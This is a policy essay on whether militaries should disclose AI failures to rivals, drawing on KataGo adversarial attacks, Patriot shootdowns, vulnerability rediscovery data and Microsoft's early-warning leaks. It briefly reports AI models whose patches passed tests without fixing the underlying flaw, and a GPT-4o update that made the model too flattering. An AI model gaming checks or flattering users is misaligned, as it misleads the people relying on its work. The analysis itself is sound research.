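A human could adapt more easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to make the ring without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people later used the pattern against several more programs. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these games, says its writer had at first assumed that no human could repeat the attack.

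The idea behind the attack therefore transferred well, even though the exact moves transferred badly. This suggests that removing test data and technical details from a failure report may protect less than it seems to, if the remaining text explains the conditions clearly enough for a person to adapt them. The idea was also hard to find. People had used and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the ring before.

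KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the pattern to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the table, "positions" means the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on hand-made examples of the ring | The original attacker never won | One won 56% of games at 65,536 positions |
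| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defence | They won only a few percent of games | One won 42% at 65,536 positions; a cheaper one won 81% at 512 but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Use a different type of neural network | The original attacker won 2.5% at 512 positions | One won 78% at 65,536 positions |

Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring. They looked much the same to a human, but programs that had learned to resist one version did not reliably recognize another. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that a new attacker beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 positions and 27 percent at 65,536. The developer then added examples of that attack as well. The 56 percent in the table came from another attacker, playing against the May 2024 version.

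Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to the ring, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no apparent reason. They concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it, but that none of the defences stopped an attacker who could train again. A report on a corrected flaw might therefore still show a rival where to look for similar ones.

### What Go does not show about weapons

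A Go program is in some ways easy to defend. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, everyone knows the rules, and the program sees the board perfectly. A drone must deal with weather, dirt on the lens, and any object its enemy chooses to build. If programmers could not remove a known weakness from a Go program, there is little reason to expect that removing one from a weapon would be easier.

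But the researchers had a copy of the target, which a foreign military usually lacks. Their attacking program could query KataGo's network without limit and lose thousands of games without consequence. A navy that tried lamps in front of an enemy frigate might get one attempt, and it would not see the output of the drone's software. Weapons also have operators, who can overrule the software if they notice the mistake in time.

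A failure report could make up for part of this lack of access. The researchers used more than 2,000 days of graphics-chip time to train the attacker that found the ring, but a reader of their paper could learn the pattern from a few game records. A rival that has captured a weapon can do such a search itself, but for one with no copy to experiment on, a report might be the only easy way to learn the result.

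### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some military failures are public in enough detail to study how an enemy learned of them, or could have. Cases in which a spy obtained a report would probably stay secret, so the public record likely overstates how often enemies learn of failures by watching.

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

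The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The inquiry thought the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. It also found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The American inquiry found that the Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

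In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, released an unclassified summary of a wider review. The board criticized the system used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between units. It also thought the Patriot relied too heavily on automation for a war with tens of thousands of friendly flights and few enemy missiles, and recommended giving operators more control.

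These documents contain a useful safety lesson for any country that operates automated air defences. They describe the conditions in general terms but do not give the speeds or angles that the software used to classify a target. An enemy could learn that an isolated battery was more likely to shoot at its own side, but would still need to isolate one and make a friendly aircraft look like a missile.

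Iraq could learn of the shootdowns from wartime announcements, but it could not have used the inquiries, because Saddam Hussein's government fell more than a year before the British summary appeared. No public evidence shows that another enemy exploited the inquiries later. This gives some support for publishing a failure in general terms, but it doesn't show that a full technical report would have been safe. The case is also limited evidence of how trained models fail, because the software, as at Dhahran, followed rules that engineers had written.

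### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Observers first suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation. She said that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognize an aircraft. Some weapons compare camera images with stored pictures of a target, and the tyres could disrupt the comparison.

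Russia has not published its reasons for using the tyres, and it is unclear whether they ever saved an aircraft. If Moore was right, the tyres worked on the same general principle as the random pattern on a car roof, and Russia could have thought of them without knowing how any particular weapon worked. For years, researchers had published work on hiding vehicles from aerial detectors. Russian engineers could also have examined wreckage or tested the idea on their own software. There is no public sign that they had a failure report from Ukraine or its suppliers.

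Russian forces could still have learned from such a report whether the tyres worked, how many they needed, and whether a different covering would do better. Without it, they could cover the aircraft and see which ones survived, but a missile can miss for many reasons. The tyres also don't stop a person from recognizing a bomber. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones, steered by people using cameras for at least part of the flight, struck bombers at several Russian bases, and videos showed tyres on some of the aircraft.

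### Guided munitions in Ukraine

The fall in accuracy of some guided munitions is the best public example of an enemy learning from a weapon's repeated use. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself with satellite navigation. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing officials and confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that Ukraine had stopped using the shells after their success rate fell below 10 percent.

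Both accounts attribute the fall mainly to jamming, but they describe it over different periods, and Patt's figure of six weeks may apply only to some units. Keeping Ukraine's assessments confidential could not stop Russia from learning about the weakness or exploiting it. Engineers everywhere knew that the shells relied on weak satellite signals, and Russian troops could change their jamming, watch where the next shells landed, and try again.

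The assessments might still have helped Russia adapt faster. Troops near a crater know that a shell missed them, but they may not know its intended target or whether jamming caused the miss. A table of success rates by date and location would have shown Russian commanders which of their jammers worked best. Someone attacking the cars' sign recognition would have had to run tests to get this kind of confirmation.

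Excalibur does not use machine learning to recognize its target, so a drone with a trained classifier may not lose effectiveness at the same rate. Russia also had an unusually good opportunity to learn, because Ukraine fired the shell at its forces repeatedly. The United States and China are not at war, so they can't observe each other's weapons this way, though they can watch exercises and collect intelligence. A detailed failure report would therefore probably teach either of them more about the other's military AI than a similar report would have taught Russia about Excalibur.

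## Whether the flaw is repaired or found independently first

A navy that has installed corrected software on every drone can tell its rival about the old flaw at little risk, because nobody can exploit it any more. It also reveals little by reporting a flaw that the rival has already discovered. Much of the disagreement about failure reports is therefore about timing. The navy has to estimate how long a repair will take and how likely the rival is to find the flaw in the meantime.

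In software security, the speed of repair and the chance of independent discovery often both favour disclosure. Makers can fix many flaws within weeks, and several people may be searching for the same flaw. By contrast, a weapon may stay in service for decades, and foreign engineers may never get the chance to examine it.

### When disclosure helps defenders

The programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity conflicts with the military saying that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to work out when each is right. Swire thought that publishing open-source code helps its defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of one can change the code. An army has much less reason to publish a map of its land mines, since outsiders could teach it little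 about where to put them.

Swire's model rates several factors as high or low, including how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog post. A hacker with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times in private and learn something each time, so a secret flaw may not stay secret for long. Soldiers crossing a minefield, however, suffer casualties to learn where one mine was.

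In peacetime, military AI is more like the minefield, because a rival has few chances to test it. That changes in a war, when the rival faces the same weapon every day, as Russian troops did with the Excalibur shell.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to Swire's comparison of computers with physical defences. He pointed out that a person notices when someone steals a chair but may not notice a hacker. Similarly, a government may not know whether its rival has already found a flaw, so it might keep a failure report secret for years to protect information that the rival stole long ago.

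In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether researchers could apply the habits of software security to AI. They compare what a publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders. An attacker gains little if it would have got the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") or if it lacks the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A major power's armed forces would often be in this position with a rival's drone, because they have good engineers but no drone to test.

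Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if a good remedy exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software tends to meet both conditions, since a patch often removes a flaw completely and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the key that opened every door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand.

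They expect AI to be harder to defend against than ordinary software flaws, but their main examples are of people misusing AI. In one, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. A drone that mistakes squid lamps for rockets, however, has a weakness inside its model, which its owner can at least try to remove.

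Their questions still apply to the drone. They ask whether a superficial change would remove a weakness or whether the weakness is built into the system's fundamentals, and how much it would cost to spread the solution. They also briefly discuss technology that causes harm by accident, where the main remedy is to fix the technology itself, and researchers could delay publication until then.

### A calculation of the added exposure

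Suppose an armed force discovers a flaw today and needs *T* years to repair it. Its rival does not know about the flaw and has a chance *r* of finding it independently in any one year. The chance that the rival does not find it in a given year is 1 − *r*, so the chance that it does not find it before the repair is (1 − *r*)^*T*. This is the probability that a report sent today would expose a weakness the rival would not otherwise have found in time.

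If the repair takes two years and *r* is 5.7 percent, the probability that the rival won't find the flaw before it is repaired is 0.943 × 0.943, or about 0.89. If *r* is 50 percent, the probability is 0.25. A government that expected its rival to find half of all such flaws each year might therefore think it had little to lose by reporting one.

But the second figure understates the risk of disclosure. A rival that would have found the flaw after 18 months still gains 18 months from a report sent today. Averaged over every date on which the rival might have found the flaw, the gain is [1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*] ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to a two-year repair, with the report sent at three different times.

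| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance the rival would not find the flaw in two years | Extra time if sent today | Extra time if sent after one year | Extra time if sent after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.89 | 23 months | 11 months | None |
| 21.9% | 0.61 | 19 months | 8 months | None |
| 50% | 0.25 | 13 months | 4 months | None |

The first two rates come from studies of ordinary software, and the third is an assumption. Even at 50 percent, a report sent today gives the rival an average of 13 extra months to use the flaw. Waiting a year to send it removes about two-thirds of that time, and waiting until the flaw is repaired removes all of it.

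Waiting to send the report can leave people in danger if the rival's drones have the same flaw. At an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent, the rival has only an 11 percent chance of finding the flaw within the two years, so it would probably keep flying drones that might shoot at fishermen. At 50 percent, it has a 75 percent chance of finding the flaw and could fix its drones without the report. The reports that would most improve a rival's safety are therefore often the most dangerous to send early, because both the benefit and the danger are greatest when the rival would not have found the flaw by itself.

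The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The rival does not already know about the flaw. If there is a chance *q* that it does, the owner should multiply the results by 1 − *q*.
- The chance of rediscovery is the same every year. In practice it might rise sharply if the rival captured a drone.
- The report contains enough detail for the rival to exploit the flaw. A bare notification would add much less exposure.
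- The repair works, and every drone gets it on the same day.
- The owner keeps using the drones as before. If crews can avoid the failure by checking the camera picture, the flaw is worth less to an attacker even before the repair.

The calculation also measures only exposure and weights every month equally, although a month of exposure during a crisis could matter more than two years of it in a quiet period.

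### Early studies of rediscovery

Researchers have tried to measure *r* for ordinary software because governments and companies need to know how long a flaw will stay secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. These are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them.

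Ablon and Bogart found that after a year, other people had discovered and made public 5.7 percent of the flaws. After 90 days, the time researchers often give a software maker to write a fix, the figure was 0.87 percent, according to CyberScoop. An attack method based on one of these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public.

After 14 years, the figure had reached 40 percent. A constant yearly rate of 5.7 percent would have produced 56 percent, so the rate apparently fell as the flaws got older, perhaps because people found the easy ones first. When a repair takes many years, the calculation above may therefore underestimate how long the flaw would have stayed secret.

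Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The study also counted flaws that became public, which is not quite what a government needs to know, because a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and used it secretly would not appear in the figures. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* disputed the long lifetimes and said most of the flaws he had seen lasted closer to one year.

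*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used public and company records of more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it, normally before the maker announced a repair.

The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent. It was 10.8 percent for Chrome, about 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android, where 77 of 352 flaws had a second report. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

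Herr and colleagues had published higher rates for the two browsers in July 2017. They corrected them in October after finding that some apparent duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from the same person reporting twice.

They attribute much of the difference between their result and RAND's to the data and methods. The flaws they studied came from popular products that many people search, often for a reward, while RAND's came from a group that kept its discoveries private. Their method also misses flaws that people find and tell nobody about, since those discoveries leave no record.

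Herr and colleagues also mention a small test involving flaws that a government kept secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, which would give a rate of 20 percent. The researchers warn against relying on this figure because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its collection leaked.

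None of these rates comes from a weapon or a trained model. Anyone can install Chrome and search it for flaws, but a foreign navy can't download the software in another country's drone. Rediscovery may be slow even for AI that anyone can download. KataGo's weakness to the ring apparently went unexploited for about three years.

### How AI changed the search for flaws in 2026

AI has since made searching for software flaws much easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes tests of 50 models by the security company Forescout. A year earlier, 55 percent of the models it tested had failed basic vulnerability research and 93 percent had failed to write a working attack. In 2026, all the models tested completed the research tasks, and half could write an attack without help. Forescout also used AI to find a new flaw in code that its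 staff had already checked by hand.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. People may have been finding more flaws, finding the same ones more often, or both.

Some maintainers of open-source software noticed more duplicate reports of security flaws. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, told a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the makers were still working on them in private. A Linux kernel developer reported the same thing. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once.

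That one-third figure is one developer's estimate of the share of flaws reported more than once, with no time period stated, so it should not be used as *r* in the calculation. If all the duplicates arrived within a few weeks, the yearly chance of rediscovery would be much higher than a third.

One participant on the list, who works for an AI company, disagreed. They wrote in oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that no one had yet claimed that any of a dozen or so reports to a major project was a duplicate.

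A test published in November also found little overlap. The security company Echo had three leading AI models search three open-source projects with the same tools. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 potential flaws remained. Only one appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and the other 100 appeared in just one model's results (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*).

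The test results are consistent with the maintainers' experience. Suppose each AI search has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. Two searches will rarely both find it, but if 20 groups search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. A popular open-source program may attract far more than 20 groups, so its maintainers would see duplicates even if any two searches mostly find different flaws.

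Whether someone finds a flaw also depends on how they search. Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anyone had published a description that the models could have learned from. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches web security, reports that one automated tool ran for nearly 12 hours without finding the flaw. Leading models found it only some of the time, but a smaller model found it every time when simple software made it read the program file by file. In an Anthropic experiment that PentesterLab described in August, 45 AI agents that could coordinate found many flaws that agents working separately had missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

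A government can't estimate its rival's chance of finding a flaw by running one AI search and seeing whether it succeeds, because a rival with a better method might find the flaw on its first attempt.

Attackers have also been using published flaws sooner. The security company VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Google's researchers found a much faster case, in which an AI agent discovered a flaw in remote-access software and attackers used it within four days of its publication.

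Most published flaws still lead to no known attack. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted attacks on only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as in its data on all flaws. The two organisations count flaws and attacks differently. These low percentages are only slightly reassuring for a military sender, because criminals can choose among 100,000 flaws, while a rival that receives a report on a frigate's drone has a particular reason to study it.

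Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch what was wrong with the original program. Bagnall made the same point, and concluded that makers of related products should release their repairs together. This is less of a danger with a weapon, since its owner doesn't post software updates on a public website. But if the navy tells its rival about a flaw on the day it releases the repair, drones still waiting for the update will be exposed.

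AI has probably raised the chance of rediscovery most for code that anyone can download, including open-source components inside military systems. It helps much less with a trained classifier that a rival has never been able to test. However, a rival that steals a copy could now search the software far faster than it could have in 2017. Officials who decide to keep a flaw secret should therefore review the decision regularly.

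### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a flaw that a government agency finds in a commercial product. The government can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, or tell the maker so that the maker can protect customers. The agencies with an interest decide together. They include intelligence and military agencies, which may want to use the flaw, and civilian departments whose computers may run the same product.

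An important factor in deciding whether to disclose a flaw is how likely someone else is to find it and use it against Americans. If the chance is small, secrecy is less risky. Lawfare notes that if RAND's low rates of independent discovery match the government's own experience, they suggest that prompt disclosure brings fairly small benefits. The higher rates found by Herr and colleagues support disclosure more strongly, and AI may now have raised the rates for popular software further.

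A secret flaw can also leak without anyone rediscovering it. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cites the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Both spread through computers around the world using a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had kept for its own use. The Shadow Brokers had leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a patch before either attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

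The process was not designed for failure reports about the government's own weapons. An agency that tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows gives up a means of attack, but its own computers become safer. A navy gets no such protection from telling a rival about a flaw in its own drone. The two decisions are most similar when both countries use the same software component.

The procedure does offer a useful model of who should take part in the decision. If the drone's developers alone decided whether to share a report, they might want to hide an embarrassing mistake. Diplomats deciding alone might underestimate how useful the report would be to the adversary in a war. A joint decision would at least make each group explain to the others how long it expects the repair to take and how likely it thinks rediscovery is.

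### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Software companies already share details of flaws with organisations that might pass them to an attacker. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that the companies can protect their customers straight away. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), the program has about 100 partners, which get up to five days' notice. Partners must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

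Microsoft has confirmed one serious breach by a partner. On 13 March 2012, it patched a flaw in a Windows feature for controlling computers remotely. Two days later, it learned that someone had published code that could use the flaw to crash unpatched computers. Wee (2012), a Microsoft director, wrote that details in the code appeared to match what the company had given its partners. SecurityWeek reported that parts of the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used.

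In May, Microsoft announced that it had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. In *MAPP Update*, Wee (2012) added that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. Microsoft did not claim in the announcement that the Chinese government was involved. The code also appeared after the patch, so the people at risk were those who had not yet installed the patch.

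The next two cases are only suspected leaks. In early January 2021, attackers began using unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Microsoft sent partners sample attack code in late February. The attacks then became much more widespread around 28 February, before Microsoft released patches on 2 March. Security companies found that the attackers' tools resembled the sample code, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked it.

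A leak could explain the second wave, but not the January attacks, which began weeks before Microsoft sent partners the sample code. The attackers might also have guessed that a patch was coming and rushed to use the flaws first. *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an article that raises this possibility. Gizmodo reported at the time that about 10 of the programme's roughly 80 partners were Chinese, but Microsoft would not say whether any of them had received the code. Microsoft has not publicly identified a partner as the source.

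In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether Chinese hackers had used its security alert to exploit a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft's partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to an executive at the security company Trend Micro cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft traced the first attacks to 7 July, the day before it released a patch.

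The first notice reached partners two weeks before the patch, which would have given a dishonest partner plenty of time to misuse it. ProPublica reported that hackers found a way around the patch and Microsoft had to issue another. Eye Security, which first identified the attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on hackers linked to China.

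The dates fit a leak but do not prove one. Skilled attackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned something from the contest. Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several cybersecurity experts suspected a leak.

Even so, that July Microsoft restricted early access for companies in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as its spokesman David Cuddy put it in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies no longer receive sample attack code and instead get a general written description when Microsoft releases the patch, according to Windows Central. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, treated the change as apparent confirmation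 of a leak. But Microsoft would have had good reason to make the change even if no partner had broken the rules.

Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. If a company takes 60 days from learning of a flaw to write a patch, Chinese officials know about the flaw for at least 58 days before customers can protect themselves. They could use that time to warn vulnerable organisations or to attack foreign ones. The rule does not prove that they carry out such attacks, but Microsoft can no longer rely on a Chinese company's promise to keep a flaw secret if the law requires the company to report it.

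Microsoft could expel Hangzhou DPTech, but people who had seen the code would still know it. Under Microsoft's revised rules, Chinese companies receive a general description of a flaw only when a repair is available. These rules are closer to what a cautious government might accept in an exchange of failure reports.

In 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published attack code for several Microsoft flaws before patches existed. SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* reports that the US government later listed three of the flaws as known to be under attack. It is hard to say how many attacks the publication caused without knowing whether attackers had already found the flaws.

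### How long repairs take

If military AI took as long to repair as a web browser, a sender could wait for each repair and still share its reports within a few months. There is little public data on how long armed forces take to make repairs, and the available examples vary widely.

The Army got its correction for the Patriot's clock error to Dhahran within 15 days of receiving the Israeli data, but its programmers could find the faulty calculation in the code, and they were working during a war.

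The Boeing 737 MAX took much longer to fix. American regulators grounded the airliner in March 2019, after its flight-control software had contributed to two crashes, and did not let it return to service until November 2020. In those 20 months, Boeing changed the software, and regulators reviewed the changes and pilot training. An armed force could also stop using a weapon while engineers repaired it, which would prevent an attacker from exploiting the flaw but leave the force without the weapon.

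A trained model usually has no single faulty line of code to correct. To repair the drone that mistook squid lamps for rockets, engineers would have to film squid boats, add the footage to the training data and retrain the model. They would then have to test whether it still recognised real rockets, since a model that had learned to ignore sudden rows of lights might ignore an attack. This testing could take longer than the training.

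If a recent update introduced the flaw, the owner may be able to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this within days of the update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Restoring an earlier version would not help with a flaw that had been in the drone's software from the beginning.

Retraining may also leave part of the weakness in place, as it did with KataGo. *T* is uncertain for such a flaw, because engineers may declare the flaw repaired when they have fixed only the version they know about.

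AI can both find and repair software flaws, but it is less reliable at repairing them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated software flaws. The models rarely closed every route for an attack without breaking something else. They often fixed only some of the faulty code, or added checks that passed the tests but did not fix the cause. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, so the models might do better on simpler ones.

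Rushing a repair can cause new failures. In November 2026 computer outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests the rush to install patches was breaking systems. A company can usually reverse a bad update to an office computer, but a drone's operators might discover one only when the drone misidentified something.

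The repair then has to reach every unit. If a navy owns 200 of the drones and can update 10 a month when ships return to port, the last ones will run the old software for 20 months after the engineers finish. Allies that bought the drone may take longer. A report sent when the first ship has the new software would still expose most of the drones.

Some flaws last as long as the weapon. If the cause is a camera that can't tell two kinds of light apart, the navy may have to keep the flaw until it buys new cameras. If that takes 10 years and the rediscovery rate is a constant 5.7 percent a year, a report sent today would give the rival an average of about seven and a half extra years in which to use the flaw. If the navy waited until the flaw was gone, the report would be a decade old and might describe equipment that neither side still used.

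## Whether a rival with fewer accidents is a gain

A failure report can make a rival's weapons both safer and more effective. If the rival's drones stop mistaking the lamps on squid boats for rockets, they will no longer threaten fishermen, but they will also waste less ammunition on decoys in a war.

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre raise this problem with both openness about testing and common testing standards. A government would have to decide whether an adversary's unreliable AI threatens it more than the reliable AI that might replace it. They don't give a general answer, but they think armed forces may cut testing short, especially just before and during a war, because they expect their rivals to do the same.

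The problem is greater with failure reports, because a rival that learns about testing procedures still has to run the tests, while a failure report gives it a result it can check on its own drones within days.

Civilian AI has a similar difficulty. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that human judges prefer. The technique makes a model easier to control, and so more useful to whoever runs it, including an armed force.

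### Which accidents harm the sender

The case for sharing is strongest when the rival's accident would hurt the sender. The rival's uncrewed boat might ram the sender's destroyer, or its air defences might fire at a patrol aircraft. A false warning could do far more damage. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times during the Cold War, and they worry that an AI adviser could similarly misread intelligence and recommend striking first. Each country would be safer if the other's warning system made fewer such mistakes.

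Other failures harm only the rival's own forces, such as a drone crashing on its own runway or supply software sending the wrong shells to the front. When American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, Iraq had no military reason to want the Patriot to recognize friendly aircraft more reliably. A state gains little in peacetime from preventing such failures, and in a war it would usually want them to continue.

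Many flaws that cause accidents in peacetime would also weaken the rival in a war. The flaw in the squid-boat case endangers foreign fishermen, but it would also make the frigate easier to deceive. The sender can't help the rival fix the first problem without also helping it fix the second. Rules for how drones behave near foreign forces, like those in the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre suggested, might prevent some accidents without improving the rival's weapons as much as a failure report would.

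### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a report would prevent accidents that would do total harm *A* over ten years, with a share *f* of that harm falling on the sender. The report would also harm the sender in two ways. *R* is the expected wartime damage from a more reliable rival, and *E* is the expected damage from revealing the sender's own flaw. The sender's net gain is *fA* − *R* − *E*.

Suppose *A* is 100 units of harm and *E* is 10. If there is a 5 percent chance of war, and the rival's improved weapons would do 400 extra units of harm in that war, *R* is 20. The sender then gains from sharing the report only if it would have suffered more than 30 percent of the accident harm.

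| Accidents the report would prevent | Share of harm on the sender | Harm the sender avoids | Cost to the sender | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly crashes on the rival's own runways | 5% | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| An even mixture of both | 30% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly shots at the sender's ships and aircraft | 60% | 60 | 30 | +30 |

These numbers are invented, but they show which estimates matter. If the sender removed the details of its own flaw and the rival still learned enough to prevent the accidents, *E* would fall to zero and the required share to 20 percent. If instead the chance of war rose to 15 percent, *R* would rise to 60 and the required share to 70 percent. A report worth sending when tensions are low might therefore not be worth sending in a crisis.

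But accidents are also more dangerous in a crisis, because a stray shot is more likely to start a war. If *A* rose to 200 while the chance of war was 15 percent, the required share would fall back to 35 percent. Officials would miss this effect if they counted only the better weapons their soldiers might face.

A very hostile government might also count the rival's losses as a benefit. If it counted each unit of harm to the rival as a tenth of a unit of benefit, the required share in the original example would rise from 30 to about 36 percent.

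### What models of technology races find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

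A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is larger, skill matters more, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

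| Conditions | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would help them win. Whether also knowing their rivals' capabilities makes them safer than knowing only their own depends on the conditions. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, but one that sees a large gap may feel less pressure to do so.

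*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of a race between two states, so the state with the better performance does not always win. Its chance of winning depends on the size of its lead and on a number *m*, called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, that chance is 73 percent when *m* is 2 and more than 99 percent when *m* is 10.

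They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one set of simulations with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer at an *m* of about 6. As an example of harmful secrecy, they describe the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

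Honest reports of Soviet missile problems might have slowed the American build-up, but they would also have exposed the bluff that Soviet leaders hoped would win them concessions.

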